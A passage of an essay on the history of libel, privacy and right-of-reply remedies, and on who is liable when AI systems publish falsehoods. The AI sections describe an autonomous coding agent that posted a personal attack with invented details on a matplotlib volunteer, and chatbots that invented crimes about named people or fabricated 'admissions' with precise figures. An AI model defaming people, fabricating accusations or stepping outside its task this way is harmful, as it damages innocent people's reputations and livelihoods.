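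The German rule was by far the cheapest for an ordinary person to use, and it worked within days. It didn't require the sender of a correction to prove that the newspaper was wrong, so an official could also use it to deny a true story in the paper that had exposed him. Editors got round this by printing the correction with their own comment underneath, known in the trade as a *Redaktionsschwanz*, or editor's tail.

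The right of reply survives, still as section 11, in the press laws of German states including Land Nordrhein-Westfalen (2004) and Hamburg (1965). *Grundsätze für die Behandlung von Gegendarstellungsansprüchen durch Zeitungs- und Zeitschriftenredaktionen* (Deutscher Presserat, 1977), the press council's guidance for newspaper offices, gives the right a second purpose, which is to let the public hear the other side. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), by contrast, the US Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave candidates space to answer newspaper attacks, holding that the choice of what to print belongs to editors.

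A right of correction would have suited the matplotlib case. It would have put Shambaugh's answer in front of people who read only the agent's blog, as long as someone who could be held responsible controlled the blog.

### A right to be let alone

All these remedies assumed that the newspaper had got something wrong. In December 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, published "The Right to Privacy" in the *Harvard Law Review*. They complained that gossip had "become a trade" and that newspapers were using portable cameras to pry into private homes. Warren had married a senator's daughter, and the society pages had covered his family for years.

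Warren and Brandeis thought libel law could not help because it protects a person's standing with other people. Someone whose private letters or illness appeared in the paper might be miserable without losing any standing, and libel law offered nothing if the report was true. So they turned to another common-law rule, which let the writer of an unpublished letter stop others from printing it, even when the letter had no literary value. They argued that this rule must protect the writer's peace of mind rather than property, since there was nothing of value to own, and that it should therefore also cover facts nobody had written down. They called this the right "to be let alone", a phrase they borrowed from a judge, Thomas Cooley.

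Their proposal would not cover matters of legitimate public interest, such as a candidate's fitness for office, or facts that a person had published himself. But a publisher could not defend himself by showing that the story was true or that his intentions were good.

Courts began narrowing the right almost at once. A flour company had put the portrait of a teenager, Abigail Roberson, on 25,000 advertising posters without asking her. The portrait was a good likeness, so she had no libel claim. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected her privacy claim by four votes to three. Public anger led the legislature to pass a law the next year, but it covered only names and pictures used for advertising or trade, not newspaper gossip, the subject of the article. Georgia's supreme court accepted a broader right in 1905, again in a case about an advertisement.

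When other states let people sue over the publication of true private facts, judges made an exception for anything newsworthy and interpreted it broadly. William James Sidis was a famous child prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and later tried hard to be forgotten. In 1937 the *New Yorker* described his lonely adult life in a rented room. A federal appeals court called the article merciless but ruled for the magazine.

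The Supreme Court narrowed the right to privacy further in *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989). A newspaper had printed the full name of a rape victim, which a reporter had copied from a police report. The victim then received threats and had to move. A jury awarded her $100,000, but the Court overturned the award because the information was true, had been lawfully obtained and concerned a matter of public significance.

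The right to privacy still has some force. In 2016 a Florida jury awarded the wrestler Hulk Hogan $140 million against the website Gawker, which had published part of a recording of him having sex. Gawker went bankrupt and settled for $31 million. Peter Thiel, a billionaire Gawker had written about years before, had secretly paid for the lawsuit, which most victims of gossip could not have afforded.

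### Minnesota's law against scandalous newspapers

In 1925 Minnesota passed a law to close offending newspapers. The law, as quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), treated a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodical as a public nuisance, like a polluting factory. A judge could ban it permanently, without a jury, and impose up to a year in jail on anyone who defied the ban. The publisher's only defense was to prove that what he had printed was true and published "with good motives and for justifiable ends".

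The *Saturday Press* of Minneapolis, published by Jay Near and Howard Guilford, was full of abuse of Jews. It also claimed that a gangster controlled gambling and bootlegging in the city with the police chief's help, and that the county attorney, Floyd Olson, knew about it and did too little. Gunmen shot Guilford after the first issue. In November 1927, after nine issues, a judge shut the paper down at Olson's request. Olson's complaint didn't allege that the articles were false.

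Minnesota's supreme court defended the law by arguing that libel prosecutions didn't suppress scandal, and that victims "seldom resort to the courts", especially when the story was true. This criticism is fair, and the cases of Jewett and Robinson support it.

The US Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes reasoned that, in practice, a publisher who kept accusing officials would have to satisfy a judge about his evidence and motives, and if he failed, he could publish again only in a manner the judge thought acceptable. Hughes called this "the essence of censorship". He allowed for exceptions, such as blocking publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime, and said that officials who had been falsely accused should sue for libel.

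Justice Pierce Butler, dissenting, rejected the comparison with the old licensers. The state had not read anything before publication, and it had acted only after nine issues of what he considered obvious malice. His point is reasonable for the past issues, but the order also covered future ones, which no judge had seen.

Minnesota's law overreached badly, since it would have silenced the accurate parts of the *Saturday Press* along with the rest. A court can still help with a much narrower order. In 2007, for example, California's supreme court ruled that a judge could forbid a woman to repeat particular statements about a neighbouring bar after a trial had shown them to be false.

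### Half a million dollars for an advertisement

The events behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964) showed that ordinary libel suits, the remedy Hughes had left to officials, could endanger the press more than he had assumed.

On 29 March 1960 the *Times* ran a full-page advertisement to raise money for Martin Luther King and the civil rights movement. It wrongly said that police had ringed a college campus in Montgomery, Alabama, that the dining hall had been padlocked, and that King had been arrested seven times, when he had been arrested four times. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued, although the advertisement never mentioned him. About 394 copies had reached Alabama, and none of his witnesses said they believed the charges against him. The jury awarded him the full $500,000 he had asked for, about $1,270 for each copy in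 the state.

Alabama's retraction law made things worse for the *Times*. When Sullivan demanded a retraction, the newspaper wrote back asking how the advertisement referred to him, but it later printed a retraction for the governor. Alabama's highest court treated that difference as evidence of malice.

The verdict was 250 times the $2,000 maximum fine for seditious writing under the Sedition Act. Justice William Brennan put the ratio at one hundred because he mistakenly used the $5,000 fine for conspiracy. Alabama's own criminal libel law allowed a fine of only $500. In effect, officials could use civil suits to impose penalties that no prosecutor could have obtained.

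In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a public official cannot recover damages for a false statement about his official conduct unless he proves "actual malice". This means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that he acted out of spite. Justice Brennan argued that if critics had to guarantee every fact, they would keep quiet even about things they believed to be true.

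The Court extended the test to public figures in 1967. In 1968 it decided that recklessness requires serious doubts about the truth, so failing to investigate isn't enough by itself. In 1974 it let private people win compensation by showing that the publisher had been careless, though they need to prove actual malice to get punitive damages.

The 1968 ruling gives newspapers an incentive not to investigate, because any contrary evidence they turn up can be used against them in court, and a newspaper that never looks has no doubts to admit. Careful publishers still have other reasons to check their stories.

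### The argument over *Sullivan*

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's challenge to the rule. Dershowitz had sued CNN for $300 million over its coverage of remarks he made while defending Donald Trump at the 2020 impeachment trial (Whitehurst, 2026). The majority gave no explanation.

Justice Clarence Thomas (2026), joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc*. He wrote that the test has no basis in the Constitution's text or history, and that the founding generation thought public figures had, if anything, stronger claims than other people. Gorsuch had made a more practical objection in an earlier case, writing that the rules increasingly leave "even ordinary Americans without recourse for grievous defamation" (quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Another challenge to a landmark Supreme Court free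 press decision*).

Some history supports Thomas. In Philadelphia in 1799, the physician Benjamin Rush won a $5,000 verdict against the newspaper editor William Cobbett, who had accused him of killing patients by bleeding them. Nobody asked whether Cobbett believed the accusation, though he did, with some reason. The case also supports Brennan's concern, because the verdict helped drive Cobbett out of the country.

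Critics also point to Dershowitz's case in the lower courts. Appeals judge Barbara Lagoa agreed that *Sullivan* required her to dismiss it, although she thought CNN had "simply lied", according to Law&Crime. CNN replied that every court had found "no evidence" that its commentators doubted their account of his remarks. The National Constitution Center's *During final opinions week, the Supreme Court quietly upheld a free press* reports that CNN had also broadcast the full video and invited him on air to explain himself. Techdirt's *Supreme Court Decides Not To Destroy The First Amendment Just Yet* (2026) describes his case as the kind of suit that exists to punish criticism.

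Defenders of *Sullivan* got a stronger example just before the November elections, when Judge Darrin Gayles dismissed Trump's suit against the *Wall Street Journal*. Trump had sued over a report that he had sent a birthday letter to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and he called the letter a fake. Gayles reasoned that if a denial were enough to show malice, public figures could block any story by denying it. The Free Speech Center's *Amidst election noise, some good news for the First Amendment* (2026) describes the ruling and notes that Trump has appealed.

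The rule doesn't make newspapers immune. In August 2026 a jury in Alabama awarded $9.25 million, including $7.5 million in punitive damages, to Kai Spears, a former college basketball player whom the *New York Times* had wrongly placed at the scene of a fatal shooting. Kennedy writes in *Times v. Sullivan* that it was the paper's first libel defeat in more than 60 years, and expects an appeal against the punitive damages.

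Narrowing the definition of a public figure would be an easier way to meet Gorsuch's objection than overturning *Sullivan*, after which any official with a friendly local jury could do what Sullivan did. Another option, proposed by the federal judge Pierre Leval in 1988, is to let public figures sue for a ruling that a story was false. They would not receive damages, so they would not have to prove malice.

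### Did victims get redress?

Leval's idea fits the best evidence on what victims want. In the 1980s researchers at the University of Iowa studied about ten years of American libel suits and interviewed more than 150 of the people who had sued. Fewer than a quarter said they had sued for money. Most had gone to the newspaper first, often got a rude answer, and said that a correction then would have satisfied them. Only about one in ten of those who sued the media won. The study suggests that a prompt correction would have done more for most of these people than suing did, though it doesn't show what people who didn't sue wanted.

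It is harder to show that the reforms reduced scandal. Nobody counted false stories before and after 1843, and the American retraction laws came just before the sensational "yellow" papers of the 1890s, whose owners got rich.

Libel law affects what newspapers print. In 2004 Chris Dent and Andrew Kenyon compared American newspapers with Australian ones, whose publishers usually had to prove that a damaging story was true. The American papers contained damaging allegations at nearly three times the Australian rate. But the researchers couldn't tell how many of the missing Australian stories would have been lies and how many accurate reports that an editor couldn't prove in court.

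## Who is liable when an AI system publishes a falsehood?

In newspaper libel cases, somebody at the paper had read the story before it appeared, so a court could ask what that person knew. When an AI agent writes and posts on its own, perhaps nobody has read the text.

The test for libel is worded differently in different American states, but a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant published a statement about them to another person, that the statement was false, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement did harm. MJ Rathbun's blog post about the matplotlib volunteer Scott Shambaugh raises a different difficulty for each requirement.

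### Publication, falsehood, fault and harm

Publication is the easiest element of defamation to prove. It takes only one reader besides the victim, and many people read the agent's blog. American courts also accept that a person can publish by carelessness, for example by leaving a defamatory letter where others are bound to see it. An operator who gives an agent a blog and permission to post has arguably published its posts in the same way. With a chatbot, the company plainly supplied the words, but often only one user saw them, and that user may have been the victim, checking what the chatbot said about him.

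Falsehood is harder to establish, because much of the post was opinion. Since *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), an American plaintiff has needed a statement that can be proved false in court. A court could hardly determine whether Shambaugh felt threatened or was guarding a "little fiefdom". The post gave its grounds for the charge of hypocrisy, so readers could judge it for themselves. That leaves the made-up details that Shambaugh says the agent presented as fact. He would have to show that those sentences hurt him, and not the post's general nastiness.

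The degree of fault a victim must prove depends on who the victim is. A private person has to show carelessness, and Shambaugh is probably a private person, though the operator's lawyer could argue that he had joined a public dispute about AI contributions. If a judge agreed, Shambaugh would have to prove, under *Sullivan*, that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. By the operator's account nobody had read the post, so nobody could have known or doubted what it said. *Defamation and AI*, from the legal podcast Law, disrupted, notes that defamation law assumes a human speaker with some degree of fault, and that with model output it is unclear who the speaker is.

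Strangers thinking worse of Shambaugh counts as harm, but he would also find it difficult to put a dollar figure on it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has better evidence. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025), which quotes the *New York Times*, customers told the company they had cancelled after reading in Google search results that it had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. The company estimates that it lost $25 million in sales in 2024 and is seeking more than $110 million, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Those are its own figures, but few libel plaintiffs can produce customers who name the false statement as their reason for leaving.

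### How online services escaped liability

Before the web, American law distinguished between publishers and distributors. A newspaper was liable for a libel in a reader's letter as if its own staff had written it, while a bookseller or newsstand was liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the text contained.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York applied the bookseller's rule to an online service. CompuServe carried *Rumorville*, a daily gossip newsletter about broadcasting that had called a rival venture a "start-up scam". An outside firm uploaded it, and CompuServe had no chance to read it first. The judge ruled for CompuServe because it neither knew nor had reason to know about the statements.

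Prodigy, a competitor, moderated its users' posts more actively and fared worse in court. In 1994 an anonymous user of its financial message board accused Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, of fraud over a share offering. The firm, whose president later pleaded guilty to fraud, sued for $200 million. A New York judge held in 1995 that Prodigy was a publisher, because it advertised itself as a family service, screened posts for offensive words and had board leaders who could delete posts. Under the two rulings, it was legally safest for an online service not to review what its users wrote.

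Congress responded in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided, and a service that removes offensive material in good faith doesn't become liable for what it leaves up. But anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information can still be sued.

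*Zeran v. America Online* (1997) established that the protection applies even after a service has been notified of a libel. Six days after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, somebody advertised T-shirts on America Online with jokes about the attack and told buyers to call "Ken" at Kenneth Zeran's home number in Seattle. Zeran, who knew nothing about it, was soon getting an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL removed the first advertisement after he complained, but others followed, and he sued the company for acting too slowly. He argued that a distributor notified of a libel should be liable for it. A federal appeals court disagreed, reasoning that if complaints created liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about because deleting is easier than investigating.

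Most American courts have followed *Zeran*. GitHub, which hosted MJ Rathbun's blog, therefore has a nearly complete defence against Shambaugh, even if it knew about the post.

### Does Section 230 cover a model's own text?

Companies that run chatbots can make a respectable case that Section 230 protects them. A model learns its sentences from text that other people wrote, and it produces each answer in response to a user's question. Courts have also protected companies that actively process other people's text. Colin O'Kroley sued Google after a search for his name showed it beside the words "indecency with a child", because the search engine had joined fragments of two neighbouring entries in a list of court cases. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, which had only trimmed and displayed somebody else's text. The argument from *Zeran* also applies, since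 a company that answers millions of questions about living people, and is liable for each mistake, might refuse to discuss them at all.

The opposing argument is that, under the statute's wording, a company that builds, trains and runs a model is responsible at least "in part" for a sentence the model produces that appears nowhere else. Section 230's two main sponsors, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, have said they didn't intend it to cover such text. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that it doesn't. A lawyer at Thompson Coburn says the law generally protects platforms for third-party content, but that they get into trouble when "they create the content".

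Another argument against protecting a model's owner is that the victim may have nobody else to sue. Zeran lost against AOL, but in principle he could have sued the person who posted the advertisements. When a model invents an accusation, there is no such person. This argument seems decisive for invented facts, but it is weaker where a chatbot accurately summarises a defamatory article, because the victim can still sue the article's author.

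American courts have not settled who is liable when an AI system publishes a falsehood. *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix* (The Daily Record, 2025) described the question as open, and in the biggest case since then, Google asked the judge to dismiss the claim on other grounds.

The section also protects users. In 2006 California's supreme court used it to protect a woman who had reposted someone else's article online. An operator might argue that the model's developer wrote the words and the operator only passed them on. That argument would be stronger for someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a forum than for the owner of MJ Rathbun, who set up the blog and ran the agent on a file telling it to hold strong opinions. By giving those instructions, the owner seems to have helped develop the content.

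### A false summary that nobody believed

OpenAI won the first American case to reach a judgment. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money as its treasurer. Walters had never held that post, and the lawsuit had nothing to do with him.

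Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Judge Tracie Cason let the case go ahead without explaining why, then ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds.

The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) stresses the warnings that ChatGPT can be inaccurate and Riehl's admission that he didn't believe the answer. Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* adds that, by OpenAI's account, ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the document he wanted summarised.

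The second ground was lack of fault. Cason found neither actual malice nor ordinary negligence. OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn say they defeated the negligence claim by showing that the company led the industry in reducing invented answers and worked hard to warn users about the rest. The third ground was lack of harm, since Riehl published nothing and Walters could not show that he had lost anything.

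The result looks right on those facts, since Walters suffered no harm and that alone would have decided the case. The reasoning about warnings is more troubling if courts apply it widely, because a newspaper can't escape libel by printing "some of this may be wrong" under its title. The warning is also lost when the text is published elsewhere. Readers of MJ Rathbun's blog saw no notice from a model developer, and many believed the agent even though it didn't hide that it was an AI.

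The negligence finding has a similar weakness. Doing better than one's competitors shows care only if the competitors are careful. American courts have held since the 1930s that a whole industry can take too little care. In a case from that decade, a judge found tugboat owners negligent for having no radios, although few tugs carried them.

### Google's own words

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich reached the opposite result about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Overviews had described two publishers in the same media group as "often perceived as a scam", according to TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. The summaries also mentioned subscription traps and accused the publishers of using different names to make themselves hard to identify. These claims came from material about other companies. After Google failed to respond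 adequately to a formal demand to stop, the publishers asked for an injunction, which the court granted almost in full.

PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons for denying Google the privilege: an Overview uses its own wording, it contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and if the court treated Overviews like search results, people wronged by the software would have no legal remedy. Google now faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats one of the claims.

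Google said that users could check the links. The judges did not accept that this was the users' job, and checking would have settled little because no linked page made the accusation. The judges also gave the summaries little protection as free speech. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) quotes their view that an AI's opinion is "the result of an algorithm" rather than anyone's conviction.

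Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The remedy matters as much as the theory, because a German court can order someone to stop repeating a false statement without finding that they were careless. The judges therefore did not have to consider what anyone at Google knew. If Walters had been able to ask only for an order against repetition, fault and damages, two of the three grounds on which he lost, would have mattered much less.

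The order is provisional and doesn't bind other German courts, and Google announced in June that it would appeal. The security writer Bruce Schneier, whom Moody quotes, expects that similar rulings elsewhere would make many commercial agents unprofitable, and says he is "OK with this outcome". Such rulings would affect hobbyists' agents less, because there is no revenue to lose and an injunction has to name a defendant, who may be hard to identify.

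### A chatbot's confession

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, has brought the most ambitious American case. He first sued Meta over false statements by its AI, including that he took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. According to 蕃新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of such disputes, that suit ended in an August 2025 settlement that made him an adviser to Meta on political bias and invented answers in its AI.

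In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google. His complaint lists 22 false outputs in about two months, including claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, had shot a man in the leg and had abused an ex-wife who doesn't exist. On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026).

The parties agreed, for this motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. Because a company has no mind of its own, he must eventually show that the particular people at Google responsible for the publication knew the statements were false or didn't care whether they were.

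One issue in Starbuck's case against Google is whether the company had notice. Starbuck complained publicly about Google's Bard chatbot in December 2023 and again in February 2024, tagging the chief executive both times. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. His lawyers sent letters to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 outputs listed in the case dates from 14 August, so Starbuck can argue that Google knew of the problem before any of them appeared.

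The other is the chatbot's account of itself. Starbuck alleges that it generated admissions of "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives disliked, and of having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he wanted the court to believe these admissions but nothing else the AI generated. Adams called the theory sensational but thought it possible that the system could review its own design and report on it accurately. A Delaware judge at this stage asks only whether an allegation is possible, so Adams let the theory stand.

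The chatbot's admission is probably another fabrication. A language model has no general access to its maker's motives or its own usage records, and it will supply an exact-looking figure if a question seems to call for one. Google's logs should settle the matter, and Starbuck's suit has reached the stage where he can ask for them.

The notice theory is much sounder and could spread to other cases. It requires only that someone learned the system kept producing a falsehood and did nothing about it, even if nobody read the text before it appeared. But the letters must have identified the false statements and reached the people who could have fixed them, and nobody has yet put the letters before the court.

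Adams distinguished the Georgia ruling on two points. Cason ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, including unchallenged expert testimony about the warnings, whereas Google's warnings were not yet in the record. Delaware law also doesn't require a plaintiff to show that the reader believed the statement. Starbuck still has to find people who read the claims. He says two strangers asked him about the claims in 2025, but his lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that identifying them could be a problem.

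Other disputes are further behind:

- A federal judge sent Wolf River's case back to a Minnesota state court in January 2026 because Google had been late in moving it. 蕃新聞 found no ruling on the substance by mid-November.
- A Utah man named Murray is suing Google over an alleged false accusation of sex crimes. According to a complaint excerpted in Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?*, people refused to believe his denials, and he lost clients and contracts.
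- On 20 November Satterfield (2026), in *When AI defames, is a human to blame?*, reported on a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case over AI-generated content.
- Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, dropped the matter without suing. ChatGPT had said he went to prison for bribery, when he had in fact exposed the scandal.

### Who controls what

Walters, Starbuck and the Munich publishers could easily choose whom to sue, because in each case one company had built the model, run it and shown the text to the public. With a self-publishing agent, different people do those things.

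| | In the matplotlib case | Control before publication | Control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Several companies, which the operator switched between | Trains the model to refuse personal attacks or admit uncertainty | Can close the operator's account |
| Author of the agent software | The developers of OpenClaw | Chooses the defaults, such as whether a post needs approval | Almost none over copies people have installed |
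| Operator | Anonymous | Writes the instructions, opens the accounts, can insist on reading each post | Can delete the post and stop the agent |
| Host | GitHub | None | Can take the page down, and holds account records |

The operator is the obvious first defendant because only the operator could have read the post before it went out and known what it was for. MJ Rathbun's operator instead told the agent to respond without asking. A jury could easily call that careless, given that the agent had a blog and tended to be confrontational.

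A developer has better means of preventing harm in general but worse means of preventing any particular harm. It can make a model less likely to attack named people, which reduces the risk across all its customers. But it sees only the requests sent to its model and not what gets published, and in this case no single developer saw even all the requests. If people can download the model, the developer can't even stop a user by closing their account.

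The software's developer is like someone who gives away a printing press, and courts rarely hold toolmakers liable for what other people print. The case against the developer is stronger if the software posts publicly by default and makes the approval step hard to find, because the developer could have designed it differently.

Hosts have almost no liability in the United States. In the European Union, a host keeps its protection from liability only if it acts promptly once it knows of illegal content, so complaints matter more there. American hosts can still provide evidence to victims. For example, Shambaugh could sue an unnamed defendant and ask a judge to order GitHub to hand over its account records.

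Judges grant such orders sparingly. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a Delaware town councilman wanted to identify an anonymous critic who had called him paranoid. The state's supreme court required him to produce real evidence of libel first, then ruled against him because readers would have taken the remarks as opinion. Shambaugh would face the same obstacle, and the account records might contain only a throwaway email address.

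A liability cascade like Germany's in 1874 would let the victim sue the next party up the chain when the operator is out of reach. American law has no such general rule. In practice, plaintiffs sue whoever has money, usually the developer.

### Blaming the machine

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares to a family funeral, and it wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. When he went to a Canadian tribunal, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and in 2024 ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$800.

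Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to civil claims generally and covers both developers and operators. It probably also covers software authors and companies that adapt someone else's model.

The law still lets defendants dispute that they caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame another person. MJ Rathbun's operator couldn't avoid responsibility by telling a California jury that the agent acted alone, but could argue that a reasonable person would not have expected a bug-fixing agent to write a personal attack. These arguments are legally different, though they may sound nearly the same to a jury. The second should also weaken over time, because an operator who has heard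 of the matplotlib case can't claim surprise as plausibly as one could before February 2026.

AB 316 has even less effect on actual malice. One possible defence that Crowell & Moring list is that an invented answer results from no human choice and so can't amount to knowledge or recklessness. A court could treat this as a reworded version of the defence AB 316 forbids, or as an argument that the plaintiff hasn't proved an element of the claim, which AB 316 still leaves the plaintiff to prove. The second reading seems more natural, because the burden of proving malice comes from the Constitution and a state can't remove it.

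The statute therefore helps most where the plaintiff has to prove only negligence and the company might otherwise have blamed its own product. A developer and an operator can still blame each other.

### Negligence, strict liability and agency

Tenzer argues in *Defamation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that libel claims remain viable because there are people and companies behind every AI system and other people repeat what it produces. Lawyers disagree about the standard those people should have to meet.

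Under a negligence standard, a defendant is liable if it failed to take reasonable care. Most states already apply this standard when the plaintiff is a private person. In 2023 Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, proposed a version for chatbots, under which a company that learns its model is producing a specific falsehood about someone would have to block it or be liable for the consequences. For an operator, reasonable care might mean reading any post that names a private person.

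The strongest objection to liability after notice, given by the judges in *Zeran*, is that a politician can complain about a true story as easily as a false one, and the company has every reason to block both. Language models make this worse because they can repeat a blocked claim in new words, and a block broad enough to catch every wording can stop the model from mentioning the person at all. Walters's defeat shows a second difficulty, the cost of suing. A plaintiff needs an expert to explain what the developer should have done differently, and Walters's side didn't answer OpenAI's expert.

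Strict liability would make the publisher pay for a damaging falsehood however careful it had been. English law once held newspapers to this standard. In 1908 the *Sunday Chronicle* ran a humorous sketch about a churchwarden named Artemus Jones enjoying himself in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. The paper said it had invented the character. A real barrister named Artemus Jones sued, his friends testified that they thought the article was about him, and he won £1,750. This is among the closest precedents for a model that makes up a story and attaches a real person's name to it.

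Under strict liability, victims would not have to establish what an engineer or operator knew, and companies would have to treat damages for false statements as a cost of doing business. But strict liability for libel is probably unconstitutional in the United States. The Supreme Court held in 1974 that states may not impose libel liability without fault, at least where the subject is of public concern. A state could try the Munich court's reasoning and argue that an algorithm's output is nobody's speech. American judges would be reluctant to agree, because people have a right to read as well as to write, and a government free to penalise machine-written text could suppress much that readers want.

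The third approach borrows from employment law. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. Under this approach, whoever deploys an AI agent would be liable for its actions in the same way. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin reached a related result by a different route in 2024. They argued that because software has no intentions, the law should hold the people who use it to objective standards of conduct, and that people should not be able to lower the standard they have to meet by handing a job to a machine.

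One objection to the employment comparison is that an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute's standard summary of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. That can be worse for the operator, since people are normally responsible for what they do with their tools. But the case then depends on whether the operator was at fault, which the employment comparison was supposed to make unnecessary to prove.

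A deeper difficulty is that employers aren't liable for everything their workers do. A delivery company pays when its driver hits someone on the route, but usually doesn't when the driver takes the van on a private errand. MJ Rathbun's job was to fix bugs in scientific software, so its operator could argue that the attack on Shambaugh fell outside that job. That argument is close to the autonomy defence that AB 316 forbids. The operator would probably lose, having told the agent to keep a blog and to answer critics without asking permission. An operator would have a much better case if they had given narrower instructions and the agent had opened a blog unprompted.

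## What let readers trust cheap print?

Few readers ever sue a publisher, so they have usually had to decide for themselves whether to believe a pamphlet or a newspaper. The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis, interviewed for the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, says that people at first didn't trust print at all, because anybody could print a pamphlet and its origin was unclear. He overstates this, since printers sold plenty of Bibles, law books and grammars from the start. But buyers needed some way to tell careful work from careless work, and the book trade found several that required little or no law.

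### Names, indexes and reviews

Printers began by naming themselves in their books. Johann Fust and Peter Schöffer put their names and the date at the end of a psalter they printed in Mainz in 1457, more than seventy years before imperial law required a printer's name. Aldus Manutius of Venice marked his books with a dolphin and anchor from 1502, and scholars across Europe bought his Greek and Latin classics because his editors were good. Printers in Lyon copied the books, including the typeface. In 1503 Aldus published a list of misprints that identified the copies, and the Lyon printers used the list to correct their editions.

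In London a bookseller's name could stand in for an author's. Most new novels of the later eighteenth century didn't name their author, but the title page usually named the bookseller. A reader who saw Robert Dodsley's name on a book of poems knew that he had also published Samuel Johnson and Thomas Gray. From the 1790s, buyers could expect ghosts and ruined castles in a Minerva Press novel, but they couldn't tell from the publisher's name whether it was any good.

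Reference books helped readers find and compare what others had written. In 1545 the Swiss physician Conrad Gessner catalogued some 10,000 works in Latin, Greek and Hebrew, often adding a summary or an opinion. Pierre Bayle planned his dictionary, published in 1697, as a list of mistakes in other reference books.

Review journals came next. The *Monthly Review* (1749) and the *Critical Review* (1756) tried to review nearly every new publication in Britain, if only in a line or two. Their independence was doubtful. Ralph Griffiths, who owned the *Monthly*, was also a bookseller, and in 1750 his journal praised a toned-down version of the erotic novel *Fanny Hill* that he had published. By the 1820s the publisher Henry Colburn held shares in magazines that reviewed his books. Charles Dilke, who took over the *Athenaeum* in 1830, refused such arrangements and halved the price to fourpence. Sales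 reportedly rose sixfold, though some of that rise must have come from the lower price.

Reviewers also ran short of time, as arXiv's moderators have. The *Edinburgh Review*, founded in 1802, gave up on covering every new book and instead wrote at length about a few.

### Why American newspapers became less partisan

Readers of a daily paper couldn't wait for a review. In the United States, most also knew that their paper took sides, because it openly supported a party. By 1920, most big-city papers at least claimed to be independent.

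In *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006) traced this change through newspaper directories for 152 cities. They used a broad definition of independence, which includes papers listed as "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic", and a strict one that excludes them.

| Per cent | 1870 | 1880 | 1890 | 1900 | 1910 | 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dailies that were independent (broad) | 11 | 30 | 35 | 34 | 45 | 62 |
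| Circulation of independents (broad) | 26 | 53 | 51 | 42 | 52 | 73 |
| Circulation of independents (strict) | 26 | 51 | 46 | 39 | 41 | 44 |

A newspaper can call itself independent and still be biased, so the researchers also looked at the language newspapers used. They searched scanned newspapers for "slander", a word papers used to dismiss stories they disliked, and divided the count by the count for "January" to adjust for the growing amount of text. "Slander" appeared about a twelfth as often as "January" in the 1850s and about a thirtieth as often by the 1920s. Most of these newspapers came from small towns, so this evidence is separate from the figures for big cities.

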